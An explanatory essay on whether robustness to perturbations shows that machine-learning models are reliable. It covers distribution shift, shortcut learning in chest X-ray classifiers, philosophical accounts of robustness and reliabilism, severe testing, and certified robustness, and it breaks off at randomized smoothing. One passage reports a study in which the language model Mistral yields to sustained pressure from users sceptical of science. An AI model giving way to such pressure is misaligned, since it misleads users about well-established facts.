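# Robustness under perturbation as evidence that a learned model is reliable

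## Learned regularities, perturbations and reliability

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It is robust when some property of it, usually its answers or its accuracy, stays roughly the same when its inputs or working conditions change. A perturbation is a deliberate change of this kind, such as adding noise to a photograph, rewording a question or renaming a database field. Developers, auditors and regulators run perturbation tests to learn how a model will perform in conditions where it hasn't been checked, and many of them take a good result as a reason to rely on the model. That inference needs some care with learned models, because nobody designed the function and its makers often do not know which features of the input it uses.

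### From examples to a function

The standard way to obtain such a function is supervised learning, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. A developer collects pairs (X, Y), each an input with its correct label, such as a chest X-ray with "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and assumes that the pairs are random draws from one probability distribution P. A training algorithm then searches a family of functions for one, f, whose outputs match the labels. In a neural network, every setting of the weights is a different function, and training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the examples. The finished f contains learned regularities, which are stable relations between inputs and outputs that the algorithm kept because they lowered the error, without any person choosing them.

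The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a fresh pair from P. The success rate on the training examples is an unreliable estimate of accuracy because the algorithm picked f to fit those examples, and a deep network can fit pure noise and then fail on new data. Developers therefore hold some data back as a test set. If nobody looks at the test set while choosing f, the success rate there is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. It states that with N test examples, the probability that the success rate and the true accuracy differ by δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nδ²). For 1,000 test scans and a gap of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%.

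The inequality is a real guarantee, but only for future scans that come from the same source, P, as the test scans. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case. The inputs look exactly as before, but every label has flipped, so what used to count as a cat now counts as a dog. Nobody could detect the change from unlabelled pictures, and a classifier that was always right would now always be wrong. Any guarantee of accuracy on new data therefore depends on an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

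Models with the same test score can also have learned different functions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared models that scored equally well on held-out data and differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed used in training. The models performed differently on stress tests, which measure properties that matter in practice.

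### How data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y has changed. That distribution factors in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y|x) = p(y)·p(x|y).

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. For example, a developer trains a model on photographs of cats and dogs and then shows it cartoons. The pictures look different, but the rule for labeling them is the same.

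In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses diagnosis as its motivating example because diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic changes how many people are ill but not what the illness looks like. Such a shift can still make a positive test result much less reliable. If a test catches 90% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy, a positive result is right 82% of the time when 34% of patients are ill, but only about 10% of the time when 1.2% are ill.

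In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, as when doctors revise the criteria for a mental illness, or when the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts any change in p(y|x) as concept shift. Taken literally, this definition overlaps with label shift, because by Bayes' rule a change in prevalence also alters p(y|x) (the positive result above meant different things in the two places). The textbook's narrower definition, a change in what the labels mean, avoids this overlap.

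In practice, different kinds of distribution shift tend to occur together. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The data from two of them, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), differed in pneumonia prevalence, in the images and in what the label meant. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were also 16 years older on average, and most of its images came from portable scanners. The software that extracted labels from its radiologists' reports was more likely to label a possible pneumonia as positive.

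### Shortcuts

How much a shift in the data reduces a model's accuracy depends on which features the model uses. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other settings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to use location. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit held-out images from the same source, so testing on those images could not show which rule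 the network had learned. People would call shape the intended rule, but the data don't favor it over the other two.

Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital system behind an NIH X-ray in 22,050 of 22,062 cases, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The hospital also helped predict pneumonia, and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

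To check whether the gap in prevalence was the cause, they built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out data and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the held-out score but lowered the outside score, so a developer who saw only the held-out score would have picked the model that did worse in Indiana.

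In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. They selected 433 X-rays so that, in training and validation, every image of an enlarged heart was taken from one projection angle and every normal image from the other. Their network scored 97.9% on the validation set but 39.6%, worse than chance, on 53 test images with the pairing reversed. The sample is small and the perfect pairing is artificial, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it occurs.

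*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a shortcut, which a model must actually use, from a spurious correlation, which may exist in the data without any model depending on it. The review adds that a model can encode which hospital an image came from in its internal features without basing its diagnoses on that information. After a correction to one pathology model described in the review, the AUC for identifying the hospital from those features fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the diagnostic signal evidently did not depend on hospital information.

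Larger models have not solved the problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that modern pretrained image encoders remain vulnerable to it. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a text-only model of 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers without the images, that beat every frontier multimodal system and human radiologists on a held-out chest X-ray benchmark. A high score on that benchmark therefore does not require seeing the X-rays. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists some of the cues that make this possible in medical exam questions, including an unusually specific answer option and text visible in the image.

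### The four parts of a robustness claim

In 2023 the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote proposed a definition of robustness general enough to cover all these cases. It has four parts:

- the target, which is the thing that should stay stable;
- the modifier, which is the thing somebody varies;
- the domain, which is the range of variation;
- the tolerance, which is the largest acceptable change in the target.

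A target is robust to a modifier if no intervention on the modifier within the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in the domain, where do(M) = m means setting the modifier to m, d measures the distance between the target's states without and with the intervention, and α is the tolerance. A single violation within the domain, however rare, makes the claim false. Robustness is therefore much harder to achieve over a domain that includes adversarial examples (tiny changes computed to cause an error) than over one limited to random noise. The definition measures only change from the target's starting state, so a model that was poor to begin with can still satisfy it.

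Zech and colleagues trained a network on Mount Sinai images alone. A robustness claim about it could take AUC as the target, the hospital system that supplies the X-rays as the modifier, Indiana and NIH as the domain, and 0.05 as the tolerance. The AUC was 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.756 in Indiana and 0.717 at NIH, so the claim fails because of the drop at NIH. It would pass if the domain were only Indiana or the tolerance were 0.10. Even the Indiana pass is uncertain, because the data there included only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.674 to 0.838. The result in Indiana also changes if the target is specificity, the share of healthy patients the model clears when its alarm threshold is low enough to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. Specificity fell from 43% at Mount Sinai to 9% in Indiana, so a hospital there that relied on the AUC result would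 have seen the model flag about nine in ten healthy patients. These results don't show whether the network is robust to a different modifier, such as pixel noise.

All of those verdicts concern the same set of weights. "The model is robust" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the four parts. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness without specifying these parts. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, object that the Act provides no metrics or thresholds for robustness, and that the only robustness standard the EU had adopted by then merely surveys methods for neural networks. They build on Freiesleben and Grote and want providers to state both "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" for the use in question.

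### Stability, robust accuracy and reliability

A claim with all four parts can still be about the wrong property. Three properties are easy to confuse. Stability means that the output stays the same under perturbation, whether or not it is correct. Robust accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct under perturbation. Reliability is the probability that the output is correct under the conditions in which people use the model.

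A model can be robust to a perturbation and still be unreliable. For example, a hypothetical classifier diagnoses a disease from scans using only a hospital marker in the corner of the image, which agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. It scores 95% on held-out data from the same hospital. When its developers add pixel noise, the marker stays legible and none of the classifier's answers change. They then deploy it at a second hospital, where half the patients are ill and the marker is unrelated to disease, so the classifier is right half the time, whatever the marker shows.

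| | Original hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under pixel noise | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy under pixel noise | 95% | 50% |
| Reliability in ordinary use | 95% | 50% |

The classifier passed the noise test perfectly in both places, although it was worthless in the second. The test could not have detected this failure. Noise does not change who is ill, so accuracy can change only on scans where the classifier's answer changes. If a share s of answers stays the same, robust accuracy is within 1 − s of ordinary accuracy. If every answer stays the same, the two accuracies are equal, so perfect stability provides no evidence about whether the classifier is 95% or 50% accurate.

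Stability under some perturbations is a fault. If someone replaces the lungs in a healthy patient's scan with diseased ones but leaves the marker unchanged, this classifier's output will stay the same when it should change.

The example also shows that the kind of shift depends on which part of the scan is used for the diagnosis. A radiologist who looks at the lungs faces at most a covariate shift at the second hospital, because the same lungs still indicate the same disease. But for a classifier that uses only the marker, the relation between its input and the right answer no longer holds.

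Papers use these terms differently, so their scores need careful reading. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as a combination of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately keeps it separate from raw accuracy. It scores robustness as accuracy under perturbation divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. The marker classifier would score 1 for pixel noise at both hospitals. This ratio is useful to an engineer who wants to know how well a system holds up under perturbation, but a patient would also want to know its accuracy.

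Swapping the markers would have immediately revealed the invented classifier's reliance on them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested real COVID-19 classifiers this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Swapping the small left/right markers between positive and negative X-rays shifted the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. They knew to try this because they had first mapped which image regions most influenced the output.

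Testing a model at a new hospital is a less precise check than perturbation, and it can miss shortcuts that work at both the old and new hospitals. In one study, models lost half their predictive performance on outside data, but some of what remained may have come from such shortcuts, including cues to the patient's sex. Zech and colleagues raise the more dangerous possibility that a model could learn to identify a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. That model would do well at every hospital that treats the condition but miss the untreated patient in the emergency department.

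Surviving a perturbation is thus stronger evidence of reliability in some cases than in others, and philosophers who count robustness tests among the grounds for trusting a model, as computational reliabilists do, need to explain which cases those are. One proposal is to seek a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of a model's internal parts, what each does, and how together they produce the output. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives a reason to want one. It found that two language models, Qwen and Mistral, appeared equally robust to pressure from users sceptical of science, but differed internally. Qwen's internal states represented the scepticism and counteracted it, while Mistral's never clearly represented it, and sustained pressure or a change of topic could make Mistral give way. Which perturbations give reason to rely on a model that survives them, and does knowing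 the model's mechanism give a better reason?

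## Philosophical arguments from stability to trust

Long before anyone trained a neural network, scientists treated getting the same result by different methods as a reason to believe it. Philosophers of science call this practice robustness analysis and have argued since the 1960s about when it works. Much of the case for trusting a stable machine learning model comes from that debate, but it often omits the conditions that make the method sound.

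### Robustness analysis in science

Every model in population biology contains false simplifications, so someone who derives a result from one model can't tell whether it reflects the biology or the simplifications. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and looking for the results they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments and experiments. If several detection methods that could fail in different ways all find the same thing, it is unlikely to be an artifact of any one of them.

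How strongly agreement between methods supports a result depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three methods has a one in ten chance of producing a certain result by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three make it is one in a thousand. If all three would make it because of the same flaw, the chance is still one in ten, and adding a fourth method with that flaw doesn't lower it. Wimsatt called agreement that results from a shared flaw pseudo-robustness. His example was a family of mathematical models that all implied that natural selection between groups of organisms hardly ever matters. The biologist Michael Wade had found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that were biased against group selection.

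The later philosopher Michael Weisberg turned the method into a procedure, which *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies to computer simulations. Researchers check whether varied models predict the same result, then look for a structure in the models that generates it. They conclude that, other things being equal, the result will occur if that structure is present. This conclusion does not establish whether the real system has the structure.

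Durán and Formanek's example is a 2010 comparison by Marco Ajelli's group of two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One simulation represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional simulation gave a 5–10% higher share of people infected, which Ajelli's group attributed to its assumption that people within a region mix evenly. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers have good reason to believe the simulated timing. The agreement makes it unlikely that the peak date is just a product of how either simulation represented contacts. But both simulations started from the same initial and boundary conditions, and an error there could have shifted both dates together.

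Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that a new method is different enough from earlier ones to add support when it would probably have given a different result if some rival explanation were true. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jittering in water, and one explanation was that the particles were alive. Testing pollen from more plants could not rule this out. Brown also tested powdered glass and minerals, which jittered too, and this left little support for that explanation.

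### One model and many tests

Levins checked whether a conclusion held across different models, whereas a machine learning developer usually checks one model on varied data. Every test then uses the same weights, so the same flaw can affect all of them. The hypothetical classifier that diagnoses from a hospital marker would pass tests with noise, blur and altered brightness because the marker stays legible in each, so passing all three is about as much evidence of reliability as passing one. Weisberg's search for a common structure is also difficult here, because developers can rarely identify the part of a network that produces its stable answers. When they have several models, they often combine them to improve accuracy and don't study what the models have in common.

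Varying the model as well does not help much if all the versions learn from the same data. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reached an AUC of 0.954. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) describes their checks. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so overfitting alone did not explain the original score. When they retrained every layer and altered the architecture, the accuracy stayed high. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

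Durán replies that facial features alone cannot justify the belief that someone is a criminal, however well the network sorts photographs. (He mistakenly reads the AUC as the share of correct classifications, about 95%.) The evidence was already weak by Levins's standard, because every version of the network learned from the same collection of photographs. Any systematic difference in how the researchers obtained the two groups could therefore have affected the results under every architecture.

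### Computational reliabilism

Robustness has a more modest role in computational reliabilism, the account that Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations. They start from a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A mathematician can justify a theorem by going through the proof, but nobody can go through every step of a large simulation. Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque, meaning that the person relying on it does not know everything that matters to whether the result is justified.

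Durán and Formanek's solution adapts Alvin Goldman's 1979 process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Likewise, a researcher can be justified in believing the result of an opaque simulation if the simulation is in fact reliable. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require researchers who appeal to a method of checking the simulation to have reasons for thinking that the method is reliable.

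They list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge.

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger because these rest on mathematics. But they offer no way to measure how much reliability each source confers. They also do not say where the chain of reasons ends, since each checking method needs its own justification.

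*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applied the account to medical AI. In his later work Durán groups the indicators of reliability under three headings: technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into a system, and the judgment of the relevant community. Tests on out-of-distribution data belong to the first, which he considers necessary but not sufficient. He illustrates this with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and led researchers to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib for Covid-19. The system performed well and drew on established knowledge of genes, diseases and drugs. But other scientists warned only in the debate that followed that the drug might weaken patients' antiviral defenses and harm those with immune deficiencies.

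On this account the face classifier fails because nothing connects it to what criminologists know. That may not make it unreliable, though. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and a classifier that picked out convicted people in 95% of new cases would meet that definition without any theory of crime. In a footnote, he doubts that the accuracy would hold on larger and more diverse data. A better test could settle that doubt, but if he would still reject the classifier after it passed, he is asking for something besides reliability.

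### The objection from disordered practice

Grote and colleagues argue more generally that a track record and the trust of experts are informative only if the people around a model have settled norms for using it and judging its results. Machine learning tends to disrupt those norms. Legal scholars, for example, disagree about how far judges should rely on algorithmic risk estimates, and philosophers disagree about what kind of scientific understanding a model can provide. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose an understanding of how much a model's outputs are worth, which is what it is supposed to provide.

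This objection also applies to robustness tests. A laboratory can run them without waiting for a profession to settle its disputes, but somebody still has to choose the perturbations, decide how much change is tolerable and say which answers are correct. Where experts disagree about these choices, the robustness score is open to the same disagreement.

Durán has not replied to this directly. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) comes closest, but it answers a different challenge, raised by Humphreys, that a single grave error, such as identifying the wrong suspect in a crime, can destroy trust in a system even though it barely changes the error rate. Durán argues that when conditions change, for example when people start wearing masks in front of a face recognition system, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody repairs the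 system. He adds that users must adopt a better indicator of reliability if one becomes available, and that debate in the relevant community can override the other indicators.

He supports that last rule with the example of NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. No existing indicator covered that possibility, but a physician who looked into her history could have caught the mistake. The example is convincing, but it makes the account depend even more on a practice in which people notice and correct errors, which is closer to conceding Grote and colleagues' point than to answering it.

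Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. If a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may take it as certain while a developer who knows the system's limits stays cautious, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in the other. They also hold that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes. It must be very high for the robot's radiation map, where a false belief could endanger the public.

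Most users can't judge any of this, so Schmidt and Blatt want certifying institutions to do it. The certifiers would assess the machine together with its trained users, and would receive a "construction model" from the developers that lists the main components, design choices and foreseen problems. This meets the objection in principle, because the orderly practice becomes something people can build. But certifiers need standards to apply, and in 2025 the EU still largely lacked them for robustness.

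### Reliability without knowledge

Computational reliabilists hold that a model's reliability is enough to justify believing its outputs. Vandenburgh (2023) disagrees in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, arguing that users should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that they may not be in that position even when the model is reliable.

One of his examples comes from Bertrand Russell. Someone looks at a stopped clock that reads 8:14, and the time happens to be 8:14. The belief is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right, yet the person does not know the time. In another example, the Blue Bus case, a bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company operates 80% of the buses in the city. A court that always blamed the largest company might be right far more often than wrong. But the statistic has no direct bearing on whose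 bus was in this crash, and most philosophers think the court should not hold the company liable on the statistic alone.

Vandenburgh thinks some accurate models provide evidence of this merely statistical kind. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its outputs have nothing to do with the disease. In the extreme case, a model answers "healthy" every time, and no perturbation changes its answer.

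He argues that these cases lack safety, a condition that several epistemologists place on knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in all the nearby possible worlds where the person still holds it. The belief about the clock is unsafe because a minute later the person would have read 8:14 again and been wrong. Checking a model's output for safety means finding out whether the output is true in all similar situations where the model gives it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did something like this when they combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and their models performed worse on the resulting images.

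This definition is awkward for ordinary robustness tests, because adding noise to an X-ray can never show that a correct output was unsafe. If the output stays the same, it is still correct, and if it changes, the user no longer holds the original belief. Only a perturbation that changes the right answer can show that the output was unsafe. Some epistemologists define safety by the method used rather than the particular belief, and on their definition a changed output would also show this.

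Safety also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses may be safe in a hospital with almost no SARS, but in a hospital with many SARS patients none of them are safe. Even the correct ones are unsafe, because each correctly diagnosed patient could easily have been a SARS patient with the same diagnosis. For a similar reason, Vandenburgh does not require full robustness to adversarial attacks. A zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra without being able to recognize a cleverly painted mule, as long as nobody is likely to have painted one. Whether a model needs to withstand attacks likewise depends on how likely they are where people use it.

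Vandenburgh points out that pixel distance is a poor guide to which possibilities are nearby. If a patient stands a few centimeters to the left, most of the pixels may change, but that possibility is still nearby. A hacker swapping a healthy patient's scan for an exact copy of a sick patient's is a remote possibility, even though the model receives an identical image. Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, exceeds some threshold. But at any threshold above 2%, the model that always answers "healthy" gives safe answers, and it was supposed to be a clear failure. A much lower threshold would exclude that model, along with many that doctors find useful. Read this way, safety comes close to requiring very few errors among cases with the same output in the same setting.

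Requiring stability around every input also creates a formal problem. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a model that labels some images as the digit 2 and others not, and supposes that a label can be trusted only if it stays the same under any change smaller than a fixed distance. If a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the next, leads from an image labeled 2 to one that is not, the label must stay the same at every step. The last image must then also be labeled 2, which contradicts the assumption that it is not. If such chains connect all realistic images, a label can be trusted only if the model gives it to all of them or to none.

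Hornischer also proves more generally that four plausible principles about trust and robustness together make trustworthy behavior trivial in much the same way. A sensible requirement must let the model change its answer somewhere, since a 2 can turn gradually into a 3. Letting the distance shrink near the boundary between classes avoids the problem, but then almost any ordinary neural network counts as robust, however badly trained. He finds a probabilistic notion of robustness more promising.

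### How wide a range of cases

Reliabilists have a related dispute about which cases should count toward reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which concerns all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the current one. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge required both.

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that with AI systems, we have to choose the range of inputs over which we measure reliability. An image classifier may be right on more than 90% of its test photographs but very unreliable over all possible inputs, most of which look like static. It may be unreliable even over realistic photographs. One model recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of all possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Still, it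 seems too harsh to conclude that nobody can be justified in believing such a model about an ordinary photograph. Buijsman therefore proposes measuring reliability over a limited range, restricted by what the user came to believe and by similarity to the actual input.

One could try to avoid this by describing the process more narrowly, as "believing the model about vehicles in normal positions", and counting every use of it. Buijsman objects that a user who sees only the output does the same thing whatever the vehicle's position. The leading accounts classify belief-forming processes by what goes on in the believer, so they would treat believing the model about normal and unusual positions as one process.

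The range can't be too small either. A clock stopped at 8:14 is perfectly reliable if that is the only time that counts. As Grote and colleagues summarize Buijsman's view, the range must be large enough to show that the connection between input and output is not accidental. Buijsman leaves the measure of similarity partly open, and the choice of measure can greatly affect how reliable a system appears. By Durán's account, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, although many of IBM's claims for it were exaggerated, while in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. An evaluator who counted only American patients and one who counted patients in all three countries could report very different reliability for the system without either making a mistake.

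### When a passed test is evidence

None of these accounts specifies how much more confident a developer should be after a model passes a test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's theory of severe testing adds the missing condition that a test supports a claim only if it would probably have revealed a problem had the claim been false. Passing a perturbation test therefore supports a model's reliability only to the extent that an unreliable model would probably have failed.

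Mayo herself rejects Bayesian accounts of evidence, but Bayes' rule is a convenient way to put numbers on the idea. Let R mean that the model is reliable and U that it is not. Then

P(R | pass) = P(R)·P(pass | R) / [P(R)·P(pass | R) + P(U)·P(pass | U)].

Suppose a developer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the model is reliable, and reliable models pass the test 95% of the time. If unreliable models pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. If they pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90, even though the model and its score may be the same in both cases. Failing the test that 90% of unreliable models pass lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.33, a larger change than passing it produces.

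Running more weak tests helps if their results are independent. Ten passes on independent tests of the easy kind bring the probability to 0.63. But ten kinds of pixel noise are not independent tests. Suppose that one unreliable model in ten uses a shortcut that noise never disturbs and the other nine fail every noise test, while 95% of reliable models pass every noise test and the rest fail every one. The first pass then rules out the nine unreliable models that noise disturbs, but the next nine passes add no evidence, because any model that passes one noise test passes them all.

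| How unreliable models behave | Probability of reliability after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Each passes 90% of tests, independently | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Each passes 10% of tests, independently | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| One in ten passes every test, the rest fail every test | 0.90 | 0.90 |

(In the two independent cases, reliable models also pass each test independently, 95% of the time.)

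Passing more noise tests can even lower the probability that a model is reliable. A model that relies on the lungs may fail when heavy noise hides them, while a model that relies on a large marker never fails. If reliable models fail each noise test independently 5% of the time and the shortcut models never fail, the probability is 0.86 after ten passes, lower than after the first.

A different perturbation can raise the probability far more. Suppose noise tests have raised the probability that the model is reliable to 0.90, and the developer now swaps the markers. Only 10% of the remaining shortcut models pass this test, compared with 95% of reliable models, so a pass raises the probability to 0.99. Like Brown's test with powdered glass, the new test is useful because it could have gone differently if the surviving rival explanation were true.

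The starting probability also matters. If only one in ten models of this type is reliable, passing the test that 90% of unreliable models fail raises the probability that a model is reliable to 0.51, the same as the easy test did from a starting probability of 0.5.

In practice, a developer doesn't know the pass rate of unreliable models, but can estimate it by building models with a known fault and counting how many pass. Wu and Zhang ran roughly this kind of check when they trained a network on random labels. The network failed, which is good evidence that their procedure did not produce high scores from noise. They would have needed another control, such as two collections of photographs of law-abiding people from different sources, to find out whether the procedure could produce high scores from differences between two collections.

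## What mathematics guarantees about stable models

In the calculations above, the value of a passed test depended on how many unreliable models would also have passed, which developers can only estimate. They don't need that estimate to know that a model's answer is stable if they have proved that no change of a given size can alter it. But the proof covers only stability, and concluding that the answer is correct takes two more premises.

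### Three premises

Let f be the model, c the function that gives the right answer for every input, and B a region around an input x, such as all images that differ from x by at most a fixed amount in every pixel. Suppose that:

- the model is right at x, so f(x) = c(x);
- the model gives the same answer throughout B, so f(z) = f(x) for every z in B;
- the right answer is the same throughout B, so c(z) = c(x) for every z in B.

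Then f(z) = f(x) = c(x) = c(z), so the model is right everywhere in B. The logic is trivial, but each premise needs separate evidence.

The earlier constant classifier, which answers "healthy" for every scan, shows why the model must be right at x. If the patient is ill, the classifier's stability guarantees that it is wrong everywhere in B. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that many papers nevertheless define robustness without reference to the truth, comparing only the model's answer to the changed input with its answer to the original. The constant classifier is perfectly robust under that definition.

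If the model's answer is not stable, it can be right at x and wrong right beside it, as happens with adversarial examples.

The usual measure of robust accuracy assumes that the right answer stays the same near an input x, which makes this premise easy to overlook. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, distinguish two ways to count errors near x. "Constant in the ball" risk counts an error if the model's answer at some nearby z differs from the right answer at x, or f(z) ≠ c(x). "Exact in the ball" risk instead compares the model's answer with the right answer at z itself, and counts an error if f(z) ≠ c(z) for some nearby z. Developers can use the constant version because it requires only the label of x, which is already in the test set, while the exact version requires the right answer for inputs that nobody has labeled.

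The two measures agree when the right answer is constant in B, but otherwise they can differ completely. Suppose the task is to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one bit changes the right answer, so a program that solves the task perfectly has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% and an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero.

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact measure, but they prove that training data alone can't keep that risk low. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every training example, and the correct rule is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second". Both rules fit all the data, just as shape and location both fitted the stars and moons. If someone flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, so any model must be wrong under one of them. A learner that can't tell which rule is correct therefore has an expected risk of at least one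 half, however many examples it sees. It can choose between the rules only with an assumption about the task or data in which the two bits differ.

### Excessive invariance

Training a model to ignore small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's hidden activations. The same networks were also too sensitive to irrelevant changes.

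Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a proof of stability does not always help with this problem. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One published model had a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that for 87% of the test images, a proof guaranteed the model would still give the labeled digit even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4.

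They then looked for changes within that limit that would turn one digit into another. Their program took images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly to line up with the original, and changed the original to look more like the closest match. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of a group of people agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded for 37% of the images, and the researchers succeeded for 88% by hand. The certified model's labels matched the human labels on 60% of the automated images and on 12% of the handmade ones, and the second figure is about what guessing would achieve. When the digit had really changed, the proof guaranteed that the model would still give the old label, which was now wrong.

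MNIST is a simple dataset and 0.4 is a large change, so this is an unfavorable case for certification. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable than ordinary models to edits that change the digit.

Choosing a smaller region does not fully solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how much two images differ in meaning. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same straight-line distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird easy to see. A region large enough to include the noisy goldfinch may therefore also include the pineapple.

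A better measure of distance would put every image of a goldfinch closer to a given goldfinch than any image of something else. Anyone who had this measure could classify every new image correctly by finding the nearest labeled example, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the original task. In practice, a developer who certifies a model has to pick a region small enough that people are confident the right answer can't change inside it.

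### The randomized smoothing certificate

Checking every point in a region is impossible for a large network, so randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead. It turns any classifier f into a new one, g, which adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a bound on how far the input can move without changing g's answer.

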